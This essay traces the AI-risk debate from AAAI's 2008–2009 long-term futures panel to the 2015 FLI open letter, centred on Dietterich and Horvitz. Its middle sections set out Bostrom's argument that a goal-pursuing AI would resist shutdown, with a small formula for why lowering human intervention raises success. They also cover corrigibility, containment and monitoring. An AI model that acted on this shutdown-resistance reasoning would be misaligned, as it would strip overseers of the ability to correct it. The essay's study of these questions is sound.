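# How AAAI's leaders turned the AI risk debate toward reliability, misuse and near-term control in 2015

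## AAAI, its two presidents and the warnings of 2014

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), based in the United States, is the main scholarly society for research on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2015 its president, Thomas Dietterich, and a former president, Eric Horvitz, responded to a series of public warnings that machines far more capable than people might one day threaten humanity. They agreed that computer scientists should study the danger, though they judged it "very small and far in the future". They mainly asked colleagues to work hard on nearer problems, such as programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, and clumsy handovers of control between a person and a machine. They set out this position most fully in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, an essay in the October 2015 issue of the magazine *Communications of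 the ACM*.

### The society and its president

AAAI, founded in 1979, is a nonprofit that runs conferences, publishes their proceedings and a quarterly magazine, and awards grants. Its goals include improving public understanding of AI and advising the people who plan and fund research. Three of its first five presidents (Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy) were founders of the field, so the office carries prestige.

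The presidency's formal powers are modest. Under AAAI's current bylaws, the members elect a president-elect, who spends two years in that post, two as president and two as past president. The president runs the society's business and chairs its meetings. The corporate powers belong to an Executive Council, which includes the officers and twelve elected councillors and decides by majority vote. The articles on the council and the officers do not cover scientific opinions, so a president has no evident authority to declare what the members believe about subjects such as superintelligence.

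An AAAI president can set an agenda. With the other officers' consent, the president may set up a committee to study an issue, and AAAI invites each president to address the whole field. As president, Horvitz commissioned AAAI's 2008–2009 panel on long-term AI futures, which included Dietterich.

The 2015 reply was therefore the opinion of two senior researchers, and the October essay mentions no vote by AAAI's council or members. Readers could easily have mistaken it for the society's position. An earlier version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), appeared in January as a guest post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. The blog introduced the two men by their AAAI titles, in the week of the society's winter meeting.

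### Dietterich and Horvitz

Dietterich took his doctorate at Stanford in 1984 and joined Oregon State University a year later. His field is machine learning, in which programs improve from data instead of following rules written by a person. His research biography on Oregon State University's page *Thomas G. Dietterich* lists error-correcting output coding, a way of sorting things into many categories, among his results. The method gives each category its own string of binary digits and trains one yes-or-no classifier for each digit. It then picks the category whose string is closest to the classifiers' combined answer, so the result can still be right when a few digits are wrong. He edited the journal Machine Learning from 1992 to 1998 and was the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society. A continuing theme of his work is how to build systems that "know their own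 limitations" and cope with situations nobody planned for. Someone with that background would probably picture AI going wrong as a system meeting an input unlike anything in its training data, and the 2015 essay discusses that kind of failure at length.

Horvitz holds both a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford. By 2014 he headed Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, Washington; he is now Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2011, and its entry *Eric Joel Horvitz* credits him with work on decision-making under uncertainty and on the ways people and computers interact. In 1999 he wrote about "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which a person and a program take turns at a task. In the standard treatment of decisions under uncertainty, a program assigns a probability to each possible outcome and a number, the utility, to how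 good that outcome would be. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The main argument for the danger of advanced AI uses the same framework, so Horvitz was well placed to judge it.

His employer, Microsoft, had a stake in the public's view of AI. The January post lists its assistant Cortana and its search engine Bing among useful AI products, beside those of Apple and Google. That stake is a reason to check his arguments carefully, though it doesn't affect whether they are right.

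### The warnings

The first prominent warning of 2014 appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May. *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) was prompted by a Hollywood film then in cinemas. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and Stuart Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it "might also be the last" unless people learned how to avoid the dangers. They said the short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the matter.

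In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, arguing that a machine much cleverer than people would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. A New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, quotes his comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb".

On 3 August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and urged people to be "super careful" with AI, which he thought might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced that post and a second, in which Musk hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do.)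 At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, he said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*), and called for international regulation. Headlines also quoted the phrase "biggest existential threat" from that event, but Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recorded that he offered it as a guess when answering a question from the audience: "it's probably that".

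Hawking returned to the subject in a BBC interview that aired on 2 December. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) quotes him as saying, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He called the AI of the day very useful, but he feared that a later machine would redesign itself faster and faster while people, held back by slow biological evolution, fell behind.

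In the October essay, Dietterich and Horvitz referred only to "several luminaries" and to prominent people "mostly from outside of computer science". Their one citation there is to Bostrom's book. The dates make it safe to infer that they meant Hawking and Musk. Russell was an awkward exception. He was as much an insider as they were, and had served on AAAI's council with Horvitz in a term that ended in 2000.

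The warnings were also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Musk was passing on Bostrom's argument, and both Bostrom and the article in The Independent drew on an idea from 1965. None of the warnings reported an experiment. How convincing they were depended on a chain of reasoning, which takes three terms to explain.

### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion and loss of control

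Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide to his book). A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else would not qualify.

Such a machine might arrive through an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could then design a better one again.

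Whether this runs away depends on how the gains change from round to round. If each machine is 10 per cent better than the last, ability doubles about every seven rounds without limit, and if abler machines also finish their rounds sooner, growth becomes explosive. If improvements instead get harder to find and the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Good's idea does not settle which case is real. Dietterich and Horvitz later argued from the theory of computational complexity (the study of how much computation a problem requires) that runaway improvement is unlikely.

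Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose behaviour they do not want. It could happen without an intelligence explosion. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described two kinds of scenario that others had put forward, a sudden leap and a "slow, insidious course of refinement". The system may not need to be very intelligent either, since a fairly simple program in control of weapons or financial markets could do harm before anyone stopped it.

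*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out the premises of Bostrom's reasoning, which suggest why a capable machine would resist correction. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system's ability does not determine its goals, so a brilliant machine could pursue a foolish or harmful one. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, help with almost any goal. A further premise is that a superintelligence would have the means to get its way.

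The point about correction follows from the second premise with a little arithmetic. Say a system has probability *p* of reaching its goal if it keeps running, and a lower probability *q* if people switch it off or rewrite the goal. If people step in with probability *s*, the overall chance of success is

(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq* = *p* − *s*(*p* − *q*).

Because *p* is larger than *q*, anything that lowers *s* with little effort raises the total. A system that ranks its actions by this total will therefore rank keeping people away from the switch above letting them use it, even without malice or fear. The problem is worst when the designers have specified the wrong goal, because that is when they would want to use the switch. Bostrom's well-known example is a machine told to make paperclips that uses every atom within reach, including those in people.

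The argument assumes that the system pursues a fixed goal single-mindedly, that its model of the world includes the switch and the people near it, and that it can act on that knowledge. Sceptics at the time disputed different parts of this, and Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a 2017 column by Michael Shermer, collects several of their replies. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that the doomsayers were projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, but the version above does not involve any desire to dominate. Eric Schmidt of Google asked whether people would not simply notice and turn the computers off, but whether they could is the point in dispute. The roboticist Alan Winfield made a better objection in 2014. He wrote that disaster requires a long series of ifs to come true together: human-level AI, then self-understanding, then successful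 self-improvement, then harmful behaviour, then a failure to pull the plug. He concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but improbable. His objection lowers the odds of the explosive scenario but is weaker against the slow one, which does not require the machine to improve itself.

### What AI could do in 2014 and 2015

Dietterich and Horvitz's January post gives a fair summary of the technology of the time. Phones could recognise speech, and the assistants Siri, Cortana and Google Now were "getting better at understanding our intentions". Cameras detected faces, and Facebook identified them. Software planned car journeys, translated between languages, ranked search results and recommended films. Some hospitals used AI to identify the patients at highest risk of complications. Google, BMW and Tesla were working on self-driving cars, some with human supervision and some without.

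Each of these was a separate system built for one narrow job, so a route planner could not translate a sentence. Researchers were also learning that they had misjudged which tasks were difficult. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom observed in his book that board games had turned out to be easy for machines, while identifying objects, which any child can do, had turned out to be hard. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, were becoming more popular, but Horvitz was skeptical of the comparison to brains. In 2014 he put "deep learning", the name for the newest of these networks, in quotation marks and wrote that talk of brains usually involved "a stretch of the imagination".

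Both sides pointed to much the same products. Hawking, Russell and colleagues saw self-driving cars, digital assistants and a computer's victory in the quiz show Jeopardy! as symptoms of an "IT arms race" whose later results would make them look small. Dietterich and Horvitz saw slow and steady progress on separate "wedges" of intelligence such as vision, speech and planning, and "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz described the AI of 2015 more accurately, but the warnings were about how fast it might change. Neither side offered a measurement that could have settled that question.

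### Absorbed or deflected

The complaint in The Independent, that serious research on these risks hardly existed outside a few nonprofit institutes, gives a baseline for judging the effect of the AAAI leaders' reply. The reply *absorbed* the long-term worry if it helped make loss of control an ordinary research subject, so that people in universities and companies could get posts and grants to study how to keep much more capable systems correctable, and could publish their results. It *deflected* the worry if it drew attention, money or respectability away from that subject, so that researchers fixed the faults of existing systems and treated the larger question as answered or as someone else's responsibility. It could have had both effects, on different researchers or funders. The reply may also have changed little, and the research might have gone the same way without it.

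Near-term work is hard to classify because some of it may serve both purposes. For example, a method that makes a self-driving car stop and ask when an instruction is unclear counts towards absorption only if there is some reason to expect it to carry over to a far more capable system, including one that could better reach its goal by not asking.

Horvitz's writing from 2014 gives some support to each reading. He asked what research would help people "to better understand and to address concerns about the rise of a dangerous superintelligence", which invites researchers to take up the worry. He also asked whether public anxiety about loss of control might slow or shut down valuable AI research, and wrote that anxieties needed addressing "even if they are unwarranted". People disagreed about the 2015 reply almost at once. One early reader summarised it in an online forum post as "downplaying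 AI existential risks", and the post's heading now reads "(misleading title removed)".

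## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures and its sequel, 2008–2014

By the summer of 2009, Dietterich and Horvitz had already formed most of the views they would argue for in 2015. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," Dietterich said that July, using the popular name for the runaway change that an intelligence explosion might set off. In *Smart machines*, a New Scientist news story, Campbell (2009) followed the remark with a threat that seemed more realistic in the short term, a phone virus that learns to impersonate the phone's owner. Both points came out of AAAI's Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which Horvitz commissioned in 2008 and chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

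### Why Horvitz convened the panel

Horvitz's reasons had more to do with public opinion than with laboratory events. He told The New York Times, for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that the field would eventually need to take a public position because of "the rising voice of the technorati" and the number of people worried about intelligent machines. Among the technorati, the inventor Ray Kurzweil promised longer lives and great wealth from very clever machines, while Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found the same prospect unnerving. Horvitz thought such talk sounded religious and compared it to the Rapture, the moment when, some Christians believe, God will take the faithful up to heaven. The comparison suggests that he started out doubtful.

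He nevertheless gave the panel a wide brief. Its terms of reference, still on AAAI's website, include a response to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". Members were also to consider whether the field needed research guidelines, or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. The intended audience was mostly other researchers. Grosz and Stone (2018), who both took part, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz meant the exercise as "a largely field-internal reflection".

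The panel had twenty-five members, including its two chairs. Besides Dietterich, they included Oren Etzioni, who later ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Andrew Ng, who became one of the best-known teachers of machine learning. Another member, Sebastian Thrun, had led the team behind Stanley, a driverless car that won a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005. Almost all the members were professional AI researchers. Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended, in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their blog about moral reasoning in machines. The panel seems to have recognized this gap, since it recommended that the field engage ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

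From mid-2008 the members worked by phone and email in three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on "pace, concerns, control, guidelines", which took up the intelligence explosion. Milind Tambe's subgroup was to consider the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz's handled ethical and legal challenges. Slate Star Codex's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* cites a newspaper article in which McAllester said machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". If he already thought so in 2009, he did not share the scepticism his subgroup reported.

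### Asilomar in 1975 and 2009

Nineteen of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They had halted some experiments for fear of biological hazards, and their meeting led to guidelines that allowed the work to continue.

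Horvitz and Selman discussed the parallel in the interim report that AAAI released in August 2009. They had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though they also liked the symbolism. They took from the biologists the idea that scientists have a social responsibility for their work, and the ambition to write something equally crisp that the public could read. But "the symbolism stops there", they wrote, because the biologists had needed to deal urgently with a sudden new power, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and its researchers admitted they found the pace somewhat disappointing.

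The panel therefore had no moratorium to lift, and the interim report does not propose one. After interviewing Horvitz, the New York Times mentioned that scientists might carry out some research in a high-security laboratory, but the report does not include that idea either.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper he had drawn a different lesson from it. He said scientists should talk to the public early, because people talk past each other once "the sides become entrenched", as they had over genetically modified food. The AI panel also wanted to reach the public early, but Berg advised scientists only on when to speak and not on what to say.

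### The interim report of August 2009

The chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They noted that the public, novelists and futurists tended to dwell on utopia or catastrophe and overlook the more ordinary problems of putting AI to use.

Some members of the panel recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the forms it might take. The chairs expected this work to clarify how likely and how dangerous each form was. Members agreed more widely on the value of methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex systems, so that fewer of them would surprise their makers. They had reviewed existing work of this kind, which the chairs likened to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules that keep the robots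 in his stories from harming people.

The subgroup then suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", an explanation of why scientists felt comfortable, and "a re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges". Dietterich and Horvitz kept the same order of priorities in 2015.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it is unclear how they could already assure the public that it was unlikely. A sceptic could fairly reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the dramatic claim, but that would only justify telling people that nobody had yet made a good case for the danger, which is a weaker message than the subgroup suggested.

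The nearer-term problems take up more of the report. The table lists them beside the four technical risks that Dietterich and Horvitz put first in 2015: software errors, cyberattacks, instructions taken too literally, and shared control.

| Problem in the 2009 report | What the panel discussed or proposed | Among the four risks of 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | AI methods that protect personal data while still allowing personalised services | No |
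| Handover between machine and person | Smooth transfers of control, and systems that explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties | Yes, as shared control |
| Malware that learns about its victims | Work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any such attack occurs | Yes, under cyberattacks |
| Complex systems that behave unexpectedly | Methods to verify the range of things a system might do | Yes, under software errors |
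| Liability for an autonomous system's costly mistakes | A review of whether existing law can assign it | No |
| Machines that simulate feelings | Research with ethicists and psychologists | No |

The third problem was hypothetical in 2009. The chairs knew of no criminals or governments using AI in this way, but they could imagine software that quietly studied a person for a long time and then did something damaging. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, another member, had little doubt this was feasible. "If we could do it, they could," he told Campbell, meaning organised crime.

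The idea in the fourth row, checking what a complex program might do, came from McAllester's subgroup on long-term control. In 2009 it was part of the panel's answer to worries about losing control of machines. By 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz were presenting it mainly as a remedy for ordinary bugs. The interim report has no counterpart to the risk from literal instructions, even though that risk is the closest to Bostrom's argument.

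Mitchell's own experience illustrates this refocusing. He went to Asilomar "very optimistic about the future of A.I." and convinced that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. Two days of discussing long-term futures left him more worried, particularly about privacy. He told The New York Times that the meeting had made him want to speak out, in particular about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives".

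### The reasons, and the final report

Horvitz and Selman reported that the scientists were comfortable and recommended "sharing the rationale", but they did not give it. A reader persuaded by Good's argument would have learned from the interim report that eminent people disagreed with it, but not which step they rejected.

In press coverage of the panel, Campbell reported that the members agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because no project at the time seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Dietterich added that much AI research was not aimed at general intelligence and produced "idiot-savants", systems that were good at one narrow task. He still held this view in 2015.

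These are reasonable grounds for thinking that an explosion was not close, but they have no bearing on whether people could control a much more capable machine once it was built. The lowest estimate on the panel implied human-level AI by 2029, within the careers of many of its members. The interim report leaves out the estimates, although one of the three subgroups had "timing" in its title. The public would have learned more from "low likelihood" if the panel had attached a date to it.

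The best-argued early reply came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who counted the panel among the "calming voices" he objected to. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) granted that people might well stay in control of their machines, but he worried about which people would. Machines that faithfully served their owners could still bring mass unemployment, robot armies for dictators and unstable financial markets. He also feared that the rich could buy larger minds and use them to become richer, so that nobody born poor could catch up. He accepted the panel's conclusion about control but rejected its sense that there was plenty of time, because he thought machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born.

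A 2012 book of essays on the singularity reprinted the interim report with two short commentaries. One was by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of the singularity. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and computers was valuable, and considered it the most important way to secure a good outcome. He saw no need for lone voices calling attention to the singularity, since more and more people would get involved over time, mostly for happy reasons.

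The machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel was more critical. He thought the report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, which had led researchers to judge AI by the narrow systems of the day. He wrote that a breakthrough might come fairly soon and that dismissing the possibility could prove a historic mistake. The promising signs he mentioned included deep machine learning, which was still a niche at the time.

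The panel's full reasoning was to appear in a final report, which The New York Times expected before the end of 2009. The text reprinted in 2012 still described the report as not yet issued. As of 2026, AAAI's page about the panel has the chairs' interim report, the slides from a public briefing and a link to the newspaper story, but no final report. The panel almost certainly never published one. The briefing was an hour-long session on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Dietterich among the six panellists who presented the highlights.

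Without a final report, it was easier for people to remember the panel's findings differently. Barbara Grosz, a member of the panel, listed them in her slides for a 2015 talk about the new study that Horvitz had founded. Under loss of control she put "differences of opinion within AI community" and did not mention overall scepticism. Horvitz's slides from December 2016 summarised the same finding as "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence". Both also said the panel had warned that machine learning might suddenly improve, whereas the 2009 interim report had described graceful progress. The members may well have discussed all this at Asilomar, but the later summaries fit the mood of 2015 better than the interim report does, and the report is better evidence of what the panel chose to tell people at the time.

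### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought the panel had raised more questions than one group could settle in one sitting. Early in 2014 he proposed a century-long study to Stanford University, which accepted in June. His proposal probably came before the first of that year's prominent warnings, which appeared in May, so the project is better seen as a sequel to the panel than as a reply to Hawking or Musk. The study began that December as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100.

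Horvitz described the design in his 2014 framing memo. A standing committee with rotating membership recruits a new study panel every five years. The panel spends about a year assessing how AI has advanced and affected society, then publishes a report with recommendations. Stanford keeps the reports and deliberations in a public digital archive so that each panel can check its predecessors' forecasts. This was a sensible response to the problem after 2009, when no successor was responsible for finishing the AAAI panel's work.

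Horvitz and his wife Mary funded the study, as domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015) reported, and Horvitz later described it as "endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists". The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) listed seven members of the first standing committee, with Grosz as chair. Four of the seven (Grosz, Horvitz, Mitchell and Alan Mackworth) had sat on the 2008–2009 panel, as had Sheila McIlraith, who now chairs the AI100 committee.

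The memo lists eighteen topics, including privacy, warfare, the philosophy of mind and loss of control. In its interim report, the panel had wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz now left the possibility open, asking, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" If they were, he wanted to know how they might come about and what people could do beforehand to make them less likely. He expected studies to reduce anxiety, either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by showing how to lower their probability.

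Elsewhere in the memo, he proposed studying the fear itself. Under psychology, he asked, "What is the basis for fears about 'superintelligences'?" and how popular media and stories contributed to them. He also argued that people were dying because hospitals and transport systems were slow to adopt AI that already worked, and that such delays would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns that others had voiced about AI. He did not quantify either the harm from delays or the concerns.

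Horvitz's topic on safety and autonomy connects the near-term work with the long-term worry. He asked whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act, and turn to people for help. He wanted researchers to combine theorem proving, decision theory and program verification to keep autonomous systems within safe limits, even in unforeseen situations. Such advances, he wrote, "would have implications for concerns about the possibility of the loss of control". The case for absorption largely depends on this claim, but Horvitz asserted it in a single sentence and did not explain why such methods would carry over to far more capable systems.

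### Selman on the change since 2009

Selman, the panel's other chair, looked back on it in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk in early 2015. He recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. People in the field had found the warnings, which came from outside it, alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later he saw a change of sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

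His main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Stanley, the car that won the desert race, had in Selman's words driven "around 'blind'". Once software could turn a camera's picture into a list of objects and their positions, engineers could feed that list to all the older methods, making decades of work more useful at once. Selman gave the example of RoboBrain, a project in which robots learned to recognise human activities from video and then planned sequences of hundreds of actions around them.

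Selman also pointed to deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. He took its success as support for the roboticist Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly the view that machine intelligence depends above all on enough computing power. Most of his colleagues had not expected this success, and many had given up on neural networks. Machines were also learning from crowdsourced data how people categorize the world, and companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale new to the field.

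Selman illustrated an unsolved problem with the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam" and asked what was made of Styrofoam. People know at once that it is the table because they know what Styrofoam is like. In 2015, nobody knew a general way to give machines that kind of common sense.

His "good fraction" is one well-placed observer's impression, and he offered no survey to support it. It is believable partly because the panel members' doubts in 2009 rested heavily on the slow pace of progress, so faster progress was bound to weaken them. But by 2015 the panel's two chairs had come to interpret the evidence differently. Horvitz and Dietterich looked at the same advances that year and still found "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence.

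They were closer on what to do about it. Selman saw no consensus among researchers, and he doubted that AI researchers could copy the biologists of 1975, who had been able to contain their experiments physically and ban a few of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder because face recognition already existed and driverless cars also needed autonomy. He saw more promise in built-in safeguards, either limits that engineers could prove a system would respect or a separate AI program that monitored the system as it ran. He noted that the proofs would be difficult because new or unpredictable environments are hard to describe.

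## The open letter and the first statements to the press, January to March 2015

Selman almost certainly made those slides for "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", a session in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 4 January 2015. The other speakers were Bostrom, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped pay for the conference. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised it. FLI is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technologies.

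The 2008–2009 panel had consisted almost entirely of AI researchers. This time about seventy people came, including economists, lawyers, philosophers and several people who had been warning about superintelligence. Vinge and Hibbard, who had both commented on the panel's work, also came. FLI kept reporters out, and participants agreed not to repeat one another's remarks without permission.

FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz and Selman on the eleven-member scientific organising committee, along with Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Horvitz probably did not attend, since his name is missing from the caption of the group photograph and from the biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015). Dietterich attended and spoke on the last morning's panel about law and ethics, whose topics included who should pay when an autonomous system does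 damage.

### What the signatories asked for

FLI released its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on Sunday 11 January (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). That day the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group, reported more than seventy signatories and named Dietterich and Horvitz among them (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). Their names come second and third in the list below the letter, after Russell's. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning. AAAI's magazine printed the text in December 2015 as a letter to the editor under the same title.

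The letter is short and mild. The signatories credited AAAI's 2008–2009 panel as a forerunner and asked for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to pause or regulate research, and they did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Their strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls", so researchers with almost any view about long-term risk could sign.

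The long-term worry is in the document that FLI attached, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted it as a list of projects and thanked Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, among others, for "valuable feedback". The short-term half covers economics (which jobs machines will take, and when), law and ethics (liability, autonomous weapons and privacy), and computer science. The computer science section has four parts, and the long-term half covers the same four for much more capable systems.

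| Area | Short-term research | Long-term research |
|---|---|---|
| Verification ("Did I build the system right?") | Prove mathematically that a program meets its specification | Do the same for a system that rewrites itself many times |
| Validity ("Did I build the right system?") | Find specifications that permit unwanted behaviour | Let systems learn what people value, because nobody can write it all down |
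| Security | Stop intruders from manipulating a system | Build "containers" for a system that may itself be the threat |
| Control ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?") | Hand control smoothly between a driver and an automated car | Design systems that let people change them or switch them off |

Verifying a program does not establish its validity. A proof about a program has the form "if the surroundings satisfy φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the program can still be harmful if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. Russell and his co-authors used an example from his textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake,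 because "desirable" has no formal definition to check the specification against.

The long-term half also describes a harder verification problem. A self-improving program would need some assurance that its successor reasons reliably. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the obvious way for a program to prove that a successor using the same rules is reliable does not work. The authors did not know whether this problem could be solved.

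On control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cited Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the argument that avoiding shutdown is "a natural subgoal" for a system pursuing a task. It used the word *corrigible* for systems that do not resist shutdown or a change of task, and said that research on them "appears tractable and useful". It suggested designing a system's utility function so that the system gains nothing by preventing a shutdown. The paper also quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but left out the panel's proposal to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

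The short-term column of the table closely resembles the four risks that Dietterich and Horvitz put first in October. They had access to both columns in January, but in public they mostly talked about the short-term one.

### The insurance argument

Russell and his co-authors argued that few researchers would confidently call the probability of machines surpassing people negligible, given how poor experts' predictions had been before. They did not claim that it would happen soon. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and according to the later version of the document, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours afterwards. The probability "need not be high, merely non-negligible", they wrote, just as people sensibly insure a house that will probably never burn down.

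The comparison with insurance leaves out some steps. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that researchers build such machines in the foreseeable future, a 10 per cent chance that the machines then cause a disaster, and a 1 per cent chance that research done now would prevent it. The chance that the research prevents a disaster is then 1 in 20,000. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the research is worth $500 million. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a small probability can justify a modest budget. Insurance pays out after any fire it covers, but research done decades too early may prevent nothing. A sceptic who therefore puts the third probability near zero can reject the conclusion without disputing the first two.

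### From "robust and beneficial" to "protect mankind"

On 12 January the technology site CNET ran the story under the headline *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Its opening sentence described "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though one still decades away. The BBC's headline was *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* (BBC News), although the signatories had asked for more research and had not pledged to limit it. The article itself was more accurate, but it ended with Hawking's December warning about the end of the human race.

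An article by the news agency AFP on the open letter, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), listed automatic weapons, the liability of driverless cars and loss of control as subjects for research.

Within days, Popular Science published a furious reply, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which accused reporters of lying. It included an interview with Selman and reported that he saw the letter as a way to calm people down and raise nearer problems. Superintelligence was one thing to worry about, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us", and he thought "a few people" could work on it. He sounded less worried here than in his slides for San Juan, which described growing concern among his colleagues. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that journalists had written about little except superintelligence.

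Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced that he would give $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, which FLI would distribute as grants. He also talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The doomsday headlines misrepresented the letter, but they were not so far from his views. The magazine then admitted in an update to its article that it had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence".

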